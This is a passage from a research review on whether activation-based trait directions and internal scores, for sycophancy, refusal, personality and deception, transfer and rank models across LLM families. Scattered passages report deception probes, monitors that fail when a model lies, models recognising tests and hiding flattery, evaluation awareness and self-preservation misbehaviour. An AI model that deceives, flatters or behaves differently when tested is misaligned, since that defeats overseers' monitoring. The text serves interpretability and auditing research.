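One can also turn a list back into a direction and use it to steer a model without extracting the trait from that model. The new direction is the sum of the model's own vectors $\hat a_i$, weighted by the list's entries, and it approximates the original direction. In model A, the list (0.96, 0, −0.8) gives a direction whose cosine with the original is 0.99.

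### Ten axes in five model families

Kim and Han used 300 reference prompts from 15 benchmarks, which included school math, film reviews and harmful requests. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. For each of ten "behavioral axes", they subtracted the average activation on 100 negative prompts from the average on 100 positive ones. Only some of the axes, such as refusal and sycophancy, resemble character traits.

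The average cosine between lists for the same axis was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these four and Gemma. The table gives the averages for each axis.

| Axis | Positive and negative prompts from | Among the four | Between the four and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Two datasets | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Toxicity | Two datasets | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | Two datasets | 0.83 | −0.12 |
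| Science | Two datasets | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| Refusal | One dataset | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy | One dataset | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Emotion | One dataset | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | One dataset | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | One dataset | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | One dataset | 0.65 | 0.31 |

They then trained classifiers on the lists from four models and tested them on the fifth. The classifiers correctly identified which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to 83% of the time on average when the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, and 16% of the time when it was Gemma. Chance is 10%. For telling positive from negative prompts on a single axis, the average AUROC was 0.95 when the fifth model was one of those four and 0.74 when it was Gemma. With Mistral as the fifth model, 75 reference prompts worked nearly as well as 600.

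The paper's title refers to universality, but there are several reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim that broad. One is that Kim and Han tried seven depths in each model and kept those that gave the highest similarity between families, which is the quantity they report. This selection probably explains little of the 0.79, because they used one layer per model for all ten axes and found similar results across a broad range of middle layers.

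Topic and format could also produce agreement among the models. The toxicity axis contrasts online comments with news reports, so its direction may partly track that difference in format. However, the average similarity among the four models is 0.81 for the four axes that contrast two datasets and 0.78 for the six that use a single dataset, so mixing datasets can't account for most of the agreement.

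Much of the classifiers' success may come from recognizing datasets. The ten-way test used only positive prompts, and each of eight axes drew these from a dataset that no other axis used. The two bias axes share a dataset, and the classifiers often confused them. On Mistral, the classifier recognized every gender-bias prompt but only 1% of the racial-bias prompts. Kim and Han suggest that the models represent both kinds of bias in one region, which would also explain the confusion.

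Steering gives better evidence that the lists capture something about behavior. Kim and Han built directions for Mistral from the other four models' lists and varied the steering strength from −5 to 5. The rebuilt refusal direction raised the share of responses that a safety classifier rated safe from 64% to 86%. Mistral's own direction raised it from 58% to 89%, and a random direction from 79% to 82%. For sentiment and emotion, the rebuilt directions had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own.

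All of these directions come from the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything, so the sycophancy axis reflects how a model processes sycophantic text rather than its tendency to write it.

### The Gemma exception

The method seems at least partly responsible for Gemma's poor result, although Gemma may also represent these traits differently from the other models. When Kim and Han repeated the classification with every model at five eighths of its depth, the average ten-way accuracy over all five families rose from 0.70 to 0.74, and its standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.18. If the other four models still had accuracies similar to one another, Gemma's must have risen from 0.16 to about 0.38. Gemma's layer was the same in both settings, so part of its poor result came from the layers chosen for the other models.

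Some of Gemma's lists also seem to be shifted rather than scrambled. Its AUROC for math was 0.97, so its math prompts still usually scored higher than its other prompts. But the ten-way classifier recognized only 1% of them, because the boundaries learned from the other models were in the wrong place for Gemma.

One possible cause is that Kim and Han's method lacks the covariance adjustment that Sadeghi and Becker's probes needed to work well in a newer Gemma model. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) found a similar problem with GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. It tested whether a sentence's list in one model was closest to the same sentence's list in another. Plain cosines with randomly chosen reference texts gave unstable results, but learning the reference points and adjusting for covariance improved them greatly. An auditor should try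 such an adjustment before concluding that Gemma has a different kind of sycophancy.

### A deception probe that transfers between families

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained probes to detect lies from lists of cosines between a model's activations and its activations on 48 neutral reference prompts, standardized within each model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B each answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under a role-play instruction to give a false answer. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.933. The average was still 0.821 when the probes were tested both on a different model and on lies from a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false.

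The instructions to lie were longer than the honest prompts, so the probes might have detected length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Between Qwen and SmolLM2, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. With Phi-3, transfer collapsed or reversed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Either length had helped the original probe or the filler disturbed Phi-3 in some other way, but the experiment doesn't show which.

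The lies in both formats also followed an instruction to deceive. The probe may have learned to recognize that instruction, in which case its results would provide little evidence about a model that deceives users on its own initiative.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested similar probes in more settings. The probes worked about as well as ordinary probes on the model that supplied their training data, and they held up better after that model was updated. They could also transfer well between models of very different sizes, but transfer between model families depended on the task. An auditor should therefore test transfer separately for each trait instead of relying on success with deception or refusal.

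### Relations between traits

The auditor can also compare how each model's trait directions relate to one another. Suppose sycophancy has a cosine of 0.6 with warmth and 0.1 with dishonesty in one model, but 0.1 with warmth and 0.6 with dishonesty in another. Then the two sycophancy directions probably represent different things. Each cosine is between two directions in the same model, so the auditor doesn't need a map between the models.

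Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the 275 characters they used to build the Assistant Axis. In each of their three models, they used principal component analysis to find the main dimensions along which the characters differed. They then listed every character's cosine with a given component and correlated the lists between models. The characters have the same function as the reference prompts in Kim and Han's method.

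The most important component was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to assistant-like ones such as reviewers and consultants. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates collective beings such as swarms from individuals such as teenagers, and the correlation between the two models was 0.89. In Gemma, it runs from informal to systematic characters, and its correlations with the other two were below 0.61. The third component had a correlation of only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

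The models therefore match closely on how assistant-like a character is, and less closely on finer differences. This shared dimension may come from pretraining, since Lu and colleagues found nearly identical components in Gemma's base model. However, they ran the base model on responses the finished assistant wrote, so the texts may have produced part of the match.

People's impressions of personality offer an outside standard for the relations between a model's trait directions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset in which volunteers rated 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly to brave". They correlated the ratings for every pair among 385 traits, then extracted directions for the same traits from Qwen2.5-7B and correlated those in pairs too. Across the 73,920 pairs, the human and model values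 had a correlation of 0.77, which fell only to 0.71 when near-synonyms were left out.

Part of the match may come from how the directions were extracted. To bring out a trait, Geng and colleagues asked Qwen to play characters whom people had rated as extreme on it. If people see the same characters as both kind and forgiving, the two directions will partly reflect the same role-play. When the researchers left out the characters' names in a test of 220 traits, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the names. They studied only one model, but an auditor could compare several models against the same human standard and see where each departs from it.

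The choice of traits also affects how their directions relate to one another. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* extracted three sets of traits from three model families and used effective rank to measure how independent the directions in each set were. Effective rank is 100% when all the directions are at right angles and equally long. It was 97% to 99% for the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types, and 85% for an ad hoc list of traits. It depended more on the set of traits than on the model. Two models can therefore have similarly independent directions just because the auditor gave both the same well-separated list.

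Other researchers have found considerable overlap even among the Big Five, including for agreeableness and openness (*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, 2025). In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait while a judge rated the responses from 1 to 5. Steering Llama toward openness rather than away from it raised its openness rating by 3.1 points, but also lowered its neuroticism rating by 3.5. After the researchers forced the five directions to be at right angles to one another, openness still rose by 2.9 points and neuroticism still fell by 3.0. The relations between directions can therefore differ from the relations between behaviors, so an auditor should examine both.

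The behavioral relations between traits also vary across models. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering one trait changed the others in the same pattern, and no model showed the whole pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were linked as expected in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness were linked as expected in only one.

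The auditor should know how much the relations vary within each model before attributing such a difference to the models. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for the same traits while a model played different personas, and found that the directions depended substantially on the persona. Two models' directions might likewise differ because the extraction instructions led them to play different kinds of character.

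### Convergence or shared prompts

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, could explain why such comparisons work. According to this hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they train on different kinds of data. If that is true of character traits, two large models should have closely matching sycophancy directions because both have learned what sycophancy is.

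Much of the evidence uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers run the same inputs through two models, compute how similar the inputs are to one another inside each model, and compare the two patterns. A value of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA tends to rise with model size even without any real similarity. Wider activations score higher by chance when there are few inputs, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from.

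Their remedy is to shuffle which input belongs to which activation in one of the models and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, to measure how high the similarity gets by chance. They tried this on 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while a measure of how many of each input's ten nearest neighbors the models share kept a correlation of about 0.85. Larger models therefore seem to converge on which things are alike, but not on how far apart everything is. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also relies on neighbors for this reason. Kim and Han's lists use the cosines with all 300 prompts, including unrelated ones, so they depend on more than the neighborhoods that models are most likely to share.

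Chance is unlikely to explain Kim and Han's main result. Two random lists of 300 independent entries typically have a cosine of about 0.06, and 0.79 would be surprising even if related prompts make the effective number of entries much smaller. A more serious possibility is that the prompts cause the similarity. Two math problems share words and layout, so almost any network will give them similar activations.

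Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with untrained models. On 800 reasoning problems, randomly initialized copies of 14 language models had an average pairwise CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture and that training makes models less similar. In trained models, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the later layers. This suggests that models are more alike in how they read a problem than in how they produce an answer.

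The exact CKA values are doubtful because chance inflates CKA when there are more activation dimensions than problems, as there were for every model. But Usama and Chang also found that untrained models were more similar than trained ones when they compared nearest neighbors, so the finding doesn't depend on CKA alone.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide stronger evidence that models converge through learning. For each of 1,456 English words, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word. They then took the cosines between each model's directions and compared them across 23 base models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance. In late layers, similarity between models from different families averaged 0.78, against 0.002 when they shuffled the words. It fell to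 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept each model's trained output vectors. Removing what word-use statistics could predict lowered it only from 0.78 to 0.72. Gemma-3 models scored lower than the others, at 0.66 to 0.71, but the gap was much smaller than in Kim and Han's results.

These directions concern what a model produces, so the agreement covers writing as well as reading. But it only covers single words, and a word such as "elephant" has a more fixed meaning than a trait such as sycophancy, which developers train their models to show or avoid. Agreement on words makes it plausible that models share a concept of flattery, but it doesn't show that their sycophancy directions track that concept equally well.

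An auditor can test how much of the agreement comes from the prompts by repeating the comparison with untrained copies of the models. If the untrained copies' sycophancy lists are as similar as the trained models' lists, the prompts and the architecture are enough to explain the similarity. One model's sycophancy list should also be more similar to another model's sycophancy list than to the other model's lists for neighboring traits, such as warmth and agreeableness.

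### The same kind of trait in different amounts

If the lists pass these tests, the auditor has good reason to think the two directions represent the same kind of trait. The lists don't show how much of the trait each model has, because scaling the states to length 1 discards this information. Suppose model A's default state, after subtracting the average $\mu$, is (0.6, 0.8), and a third model has the same reference activations but a default state of (3, 4), five times as far along the sycophancy direction. After scaling, both models have the same list, (0.96, 0, −0.8).

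Subtracting $\mu$ also removes any overall difference in sycophancy on the reference prompts, as the intercept of a fitted map does. Nyoma's standardization likewise removes any overall difference in deceptiveness.

Models with similar relations between traits can respond very differently to steering. Bhandari and colleagues found that traits affected one another in broadly similar ways in Llama and Ministral, but steering toward neuroticism instead of away from it raised the neuroticism rating by 3.1 points in Llama and 0.7 in Ministral.

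The same limit applies to descriptions of a model's default character. Lu and colleagues extracted directions for 240 traits and listed those closest to each model's default state. Gemma's list included "calm" and "methodical", Qwen's included "pensive" and "meticulous", and Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic". Each list ranks traits within one model, so Gemma could be more patient than Llama without having "patient" on its list, if other traits are even closer to its default state.

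## Whether rankings of models by internal scores are meaningful

Suppose an auditor gives model A an internal sycophancy score of 42 and model B a score of 35, and concludes that A is more sycophantic. The conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Both scores measure the same trait.
2. The scores share a unit and a zero.
3. A given score predicts the same behavior in both models.
4. Both models were in the same context, and it resembles the contexts that the conclusion is about.
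5. The gap of 7 points is larger than measurement noise.

Noise is the easiest of these to examine, because one study applied several methods to the same models and published the spread of each.

### Two models and four instruments

Ma and colleagues measured the Big Five traits with two questionnaires, ratings of answers to open questions, and internal scores interpolated between behavioral anchors. The table shows whether Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B scored higher under different questionnaire wordings and open questions. The gap in points is in brackets, and an asterisk marks a gap larger than the sum of the two models' standard deviations.

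| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Qwen (10.0) | Qwen (1.5) | Llama (13.7)* | Llama (10.6)* |
| Conscientiousness | Llama (2.5) | Llama (4.8) | Llama (7.2)* | Qwen (1.1) |
| Extraversion | Llama (10.0) | Llama (7.3) | Qwen (19.5) | Llama (8.1)* |
| Agreeableness | Llama (2.5) | Qwen (3.1) | Llama (2.0)* | Llama (2.5)* |
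| Neuroticism | Qwen (2.5) | Qwen (7.9) | Qwen (16.7)* | Qwen (4.4)* |

Only neuroticism has the same order on all four instruments, which is weak evidence that the instruments agree. If a coin flip decided each order, all four orders would match on a given trait one time in eight, and on at least one of the five traits about half the time.

One could reply that most of the disagreement is noise. None of the ten questionnaire gaps has an asterisk, and the eight gaps elsewhere that have one do not conflict with each other. On this reading, Llama is more open and more agreeable than Qwen, and Qwen is more neurotic, in both the judged answers and the internal scores.

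However, the standard deviations describe how much the score varies from one set of prompts to another. Each average comes from ten sets, so it is more precise than a single result. If we treat the sets as independent random samples, the standard error of a gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{Qwen}}^2 + s_{\text{Llama}}^2}{10}}$$

By this standard, several of the conflicts are too large to be noise. For openness, Qwen leads by 3.7 standard errors on the 50-item questionnaire, but Llama leads by about 20 in the judged answers. For conscientiousness, Llama leads by 7.2 standard errors in the judged answers, but Qwen leads by 3.7 in the internal scores. For extraversion, Qwen leads by 3.9 standard errors in the judged answers, but Llama leads by 9.2 in the internal scores.

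More prompts would therefore make these conflicts clearer instead of resolving them. The instruments must differ in what they measure or in how they scale it, and a gap well above the noise doesn't show which instrument is right.

### One name for different traits

The sycophancy directions of two models can both work but cover different behavior. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, a model corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it when the user pushes back. In the opinion kind, the model is neutral at first on the user's opinion and then endorses it. For each kind, the researchers collected 500 conversations in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't.

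In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84. A probe trained on factual sycophancy detected opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.91, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the factual probe's AUROC on opinions was only 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the opinion probe. An auditor who extracted a "sycophancy" direction from conversations about false claims would therefore get a score that also covers opinions in Gemma but barely covers them in Llama.

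The auditor can rank the models separately on each kind of sycophancy, or train on both kinds together. Training on both gave Baez and colleagues an AUROC of at least 0.92 on each kind in both models. But a single combined score can depend on the mix of examples. Suppose model A scores 20 for factual and 60 for opinion sycophancy, and model B scores 45 for both. With equal weights, A has a combined score of 40 and ranks below B. If opinion sycophancy counts for three quarters of the score, A has 50 and ranks above B.

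Separate rankings avoid this problem, but narrower traits may still be entangled with others, as the Big Five traits were in Bhandari and colleagues' steering experiments.

### Differences that come from the behavioral anchors

Without a shared unit and zero, which of two models scores higher at the same level of a trait can depend on that level. Interpolation puts both scores on the judge's scale, but the ranking can then depend entirely on how the judge rates each model's anchors. Suppose the default states of models A and B are both halfway between their own anchors. The judge rates A's anchors 60 and 100 for agreeableness, and B's 20 and 90. The interpolated scores are 80 for A and 55 for B.

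The positions in activation space are identical, so the whole gap comes from how the models behave when someone instructs them to be agreeable or disagreeable. Model B may just be better at acting disagreeable. This is a realistic concern because, with English prompts, Qwen's interpolated scores were all within 4 points of the midpoint between its anchors.

The scores of 80 and 55 could still be right, and the auditor can check them by having the judge rate the default responses. The auditor can also set every model's position to 0.5 and rank the models again. If the ranking doesn't change, the activations didn't affect it.

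### Unequal links to behavior

Even on a common scale, the same score may not predict the same behavior in different models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play many personas and correlated each persona's agreeableness with its sycophancy. The correlation was 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.57 in Mistral 7B, 0.01 in Qwen 3 0.6B and −0.29 in Yi 6B. These correlations describe role-play rather than default behavior, but the relationship between an internal score and behavior could vary as much between models.

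Uneven links can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are used with many different system prompts, and in both, the internal scores and the judge's sycophancy ratings average 40 and have the same spread. The correlation between score and rating is $r$. For a new system prompt with score $s$, the expected rating is

$$40 + r\,(s - 40)$$

If model A scores 60 with $r = 0.85$ and model B scores 70 with $r = 0.3$, their expected ratings are 57 and 49. We should therefore expect A to flatter more, even though B has the higher score.

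The auditor can fix this by ranking models by expected behavior instead of scores, and by reporting the uncertainty for each model. In this example, using the score reduces the typical prediction error by 47% for A but only 5% for B, so B's place in the ranking is little better than a guess based on its average behavior.

A direction can also predict behavior equally well in two models but influence it differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained probes to predict those scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

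Steering Gemma along the probe's direction moved its chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. The steering methods tested on Qwen had no comparable effect, even though the probe was more accurate there. Accurate prediction is enough to rank models by expected behavior, but not to claim that one model flatters more because it has more of whatever the direction represents.

### Dependence on persona and context

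Most comparisons use each model's default state, but Lu and colleagues found that a model can drift away from its usual character in ordinary conversations. This drift matters more if the trait direction changes with the character.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that a trait's direction changes with the persona a model adopts. These changes corresponded to differences in how steering affected the model and how well probes worked. A direction extracted from the default assistant may therefore become less reliable as the model moves away from that role.

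Gilg and colleagues' study, which first appeared in May 2026, seems to show the opposite. They trained a probe on Gemma's default assistant and applied it to six other personas. It predicted each persona's preferences better than the assistant's preferences did. The clearest case was an evil persona. Its preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, but the probe's predictions from its activations correlated with its preferences at 0.243. Likewise, for any two of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did.

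The two findings are compatible. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation, so the personas could share part of a direction while much of it changes. The studies also measured different things. A direction for "good by my current standards" can apply to both an assistant that prefers helping and a villain that prefers harm, because what counts as good depends on the persona. An auditor who wants to compare models by a sycophancy score needs it to mean the same thing in each one.

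The May study also found evidence that its result for prompted personas may not extend to differently trained models. The probe transferred to some versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to have particular characters. But transfer between the default Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist was essentially zero in both directions.

Rankings by behavior depend on context too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries on questions such as which has better vibes. The models answered with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. For 77% of country-question pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two contexts.

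Compared with their own averages, all five models favored richer countries when they had no context and poorer ones when writing the vlog script, so the condition without context was not an average of the others. The default state may similarly be unusual rather than neutral.

Trhlik and colleagues also ranked nine models by personality traits and emotions in the same five contexts. As *GYROval* reports, they measured the agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when every context gives the same ranking. It averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait. With $m$ contexts and no ties, the average rank correlation between two contexts is

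$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

A $W$ of 0.66 therefore means an average correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of contexts, and the lowest and highest values of $W$ correspond to 0.20 and 0.88. A ranking from one context is a good guide to the ranking in another for some traits and nearly useless for others.

*GYROval* found more stable rankings among the 20 models it tested, which chose between two legitimate courses of action that reflected different cultural values. The models kept the same order across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. An auditor can therefore defend a ranking by scoring every model in the same named contexts and reporting how much the order changes between them. Others can then check a claim such as "A is more sycophantic than B in these ten kinds of conversation."

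### The calibration dilemma

Internal scores seem to be either redundant or impossible to compare across models. A score calibrated against behavior reproduces the judge's rating of that behavior if the calibration is accurate and is wrong otherwise, so an auditor could just report the behavior. An uncalibrated score avoids this redundancy, but it has no unit or zero in common with another model's score.

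An internal score could still be useful even if it measured nothing new, because it could estimate the same behavior with less noise. Ma and colleagues' internal scores varied less than direct ratings, although some of that stability came from the limits the anchors set.

A more ambitious reply is that the auditor can calibrate the score against visible behavior, then use it where behavior is absent or disguised. For example, two models with the same flattery ratings in ordinary chats might still have different internal scores when they answer yes-or-no questions, where the judge can't see any flattery. A model might also recognize a test and avoid flattering the user until the test is over.

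This reply works only if the activations contain information that the text doesn't. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested this by comparing probes for sycophancy in models' reasoning with classifiers that saw only the text. In an 8B Llama model, the probe was 15.2 percentage points more accurate than the text classifier. In two Qwen models, the probes were no better than the text classifiers at a loose threshold for sycophancy, and 3 to 5 points better at a strict one. An internal score could therefore add a lot to what the text shows about one model and almost nothing to what it shows about another.

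Gilg and colleagues have stronger evidence that the probe captures information beyond the text. They gave Gemma the same conversations under a default assistant persona and an evil one. In some conversations the assistant fulfilled a harmful request, and in others a harmless one. The probe scored the harmless conversations 4.52 points higher under the default persona, but the harmful ones 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of a text, still scored the harmless conversations higher under the evil persona.

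The timing of the measurement also matters. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict how models would rate possible responses to a situation. Across instruction-tuned models, the median correlation with the actual ratings was 0.81 at the end of the prompt and 0.87 after the model gave its rating. The later activations include the answer itself, so part of their advantage is redundant with behavior. The earlier activations are more relevant to the reply because they predict behavior that hasn't happened yet.

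Internal signals can be more accurate than a model's answers. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) had models judge how well documents matched search queries. For several models, probes agreed with human judgments better than the models' written labels did, and ranking search systems by probe scores came closer to the official ranking. The researchers suggest that a model's response habits may distort its internal estimate when it writes an answer. This supports using probes to correct for such habits, but in this study humans had already established the right answers, and nobody can do that for a hidden disposition.

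The calibration must also hold when a model hides the behavior, which is a harder requirement to meet. In Jayabahu's secret-bit experiment, two probes were perfect on new honest conversations, but only one stayed accurate when the model lied. An auditor could not have told from the honest conversations which probe to trust.

The failed transfer to the sadistic Qwen is also a warning that training that gives a model a bad character can make its internal score unreliable. An auditor would most want an internal score for such a model.

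A high internal sycophancy score in a model that behaves mildly might reflect a concealed disposition to flatter, or only a representation that the user wants flattery, so such a case can't show whether the ranking is meaningful. Researchers could test the ranking by training models to conceal known degrees of sycophancy until a certain signal appears. They would calibrate the scores on other models, score the concealing models before giving the signal, and then check whether the models with higher scores flatter more after it.

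The dilemma therefore holds only for the behavior used in calibration, where the score can't add much to ratings the auditor already has. The score might still be better than those ratings at predicting behavior the auditor hasn't observed, but this would have to be tested.

### How to validate a ranking

To find out whether internal scores rank models correctly, researchers could run the following test:

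1. Fix the trait, the extraction recipe, the rule for choosing a layer, the calibration and the contexts before seeing any results.
2. Score many models, preferably with different developers and training data.
3. Measure behavior that played no part in the extraction or calibration, ideally without using the same judge.
4. Correlate the ranking by internal score with the ranking by behavior.
5. Check whether the internal scores predict the behavior better than simpler measures, such as direct ratings, model size or the midpoint of the anchors.

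The number of models matters because rankings of only a few models often match by chance. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in six. With five models, it would be perfect one time in 120. Real scores will be imperfect, so the test needs more than five models. With 20 independent models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. Fine-tuned versions of one base model aren't independent, so 20 variants of Llama would provide much less evidence than 20 separately trained models. *GYROval* notes that, even with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give 5% false positives can give 8% to 12%.

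A search found no study that carries out the whole test, but several carry out parts of it. *STONIC* covers 35 model configurations and several kinds of response, and it includes probes but doesn't use them to rank the models. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured judge ratings, projections and actual choices in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only in one model. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) related projections onto a self-preservation direction to misbehavior in three models, too few to validate a ranking.

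Ma and colleagues' three models are enough for a very small version of the test. The table compares their rankings, from highest to lowest, by judged answers and by internal score.

| Trait | Judged answers | Internal score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | 0.5 |
| Conscientiousness | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | Mistral, Qwen, Llama | −0.5 |
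| Extraversion | Qwen, Llama, Mistral | Mistral, Llama, Qwen | −1 |
| Agreeableness | Mistral, Llama, Qwen | Llama, Mistral, Qwen | 0.5 |
| Neuroticism | Qwen, Mistral, Llama | Qwen, Mistral, Llama | 1 |

Across the five traits, the average correlation between the models' internal and judged rankings is 0.1. The two rankings match perfectly for neuroticism, but random rankings would produce at least one perfect match 60% of the time. The internal and judged rankings are exactly reversed for extraversion, although Mistral's judged score for that trait was very noisy. These data therefore don't validate the internal rankings, but three models are too few to rule out that the rankings are meaningful.

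The judged answers are also not an independent criterion, because the same judge rated the anchors. If the judge prefers one model's style, both of that model's scores will rise. *STONIC* shows how a shared component can create agreement. It used five methods to identify values in text and combined each with the same measure of behavioral consistency. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.966 or higher with the main ranking, even though the methods often disagreed about individual texts. The paper concludes that this agreement can't validate the methods.

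The choice of behavior is just as important. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) calculated seven measures of how models respond to users' opinions. Two of them, the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, correlated at only 0.51 across models. A researcher who tried all seven and reported the best match could make a poor internal score look valid. The stance-reversal test that Jiang and colleagues ran on 17 models would avoid this, because it counts how often a model changes sides and already has published results. Researchers could extract internal scores from the open-weight models among the 17.

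An internal score could also seem to rank models by character when it actually ranks them by ability. In *Claim Framing*, more accurate models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.73. If an internal score had a correlation of −0.8 with accuracy and no other connection to sycophancy, it would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the sycophancy rate, because (−0.8) × (−0.73) = 0.584.

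A partial correlation shows what the internal score adds to another measure. With $s$ for the internal score, $j$ for the direct rating and $b$ for the new behavior, it is

$$r_{sb\cdot j} = \frac{r_{sb} - r_{sj}\,r_{jb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sj}^2)(1-r_{jb}^2)}}$$

Suppose the direct rating correlates with the new behavior at 0.7, the internal score correlates with it at 0.6, and the rating and the score correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation between the internal score and the behavior, controlling for the direct rating, is then 0.09. The internal score would rank the models fairly well on the behavior, but an auditor who already had the direct ratings would learn almost nothing from it.

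### From presence to size

An auditor can use internal scores for claims of different strengths, and a ranking is among the more demanding.

| Claim | Example | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a trait | Llama has a sycophancy direction | The direction detects or steers the trait better than a control |
| Change within a lineage | Fine-tuning made Llama more sycophantic | The direction keeps its meaning, and the change is larger than general drift |
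| Rank | Llama is more sycophantic than Qwen | All five premises, but the scores only need to preserve the order |
| Size of a difference | Llama is 10 points more sycophantic than Qwen | All five premises, with equal units along the whole scale |

**Presence.** Labels such as "steerable" in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* are claims about presence, so they don't require a common scale, but they do require a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on a 70B model to predict which prompts would derail the response, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1B model that had never produced the responses. Much of the probe's success therefore came from features of the prompts, such as ambiguity, that any competent model would represent. Only the difference between the two scores could reflect something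 specific to the larger model.

The claim that a trait has changed within a lineage is stronger, but related checkpoints at least share most of their coordinates, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions stay informative across training stages. The auditor still has to choose the right direction. In Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the directions for harmful behavior and self-described misalignment were nearly at right angles, and probes for one didn't reliably detect the other. A higher score for self-described misalignment is therefore poor evidence of more harmful behavior.

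A change in a model's average score may not show up in individual responses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing a test and its statements that it was being tested both increased after supervised fine-tuning, but cautions that the two may identify different prompts as tests.

A ranking between families needs all five premises, but it can be correct even when the scale is curved. In the earlier example calibration curve, positions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 between the anchors had ratings of 12, 20 and 60. If two models share this curve, the one with the higher position also has the higher rating, so the auditor can rank them correctly without knowing the curve's shape. The ranking can be wrong if each model has its own curve.

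Even when two models share the same curve relating internal score to rating, equal differences in score can correspond to unequal differences in rating. Moving from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the rating by 8 points, while moving from 0.5 to 0.75 raises it by 40. The sizes of differences also seem to depend more on context than broad rankings do. When Trhlik and colleagues estimated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, the broad order of outcomes stayed the same when the context changed, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of 2.5. A claim that one model is twice as sycophantic as another is even harder to support, because it also requires a score of zero to mean no sycophancy.
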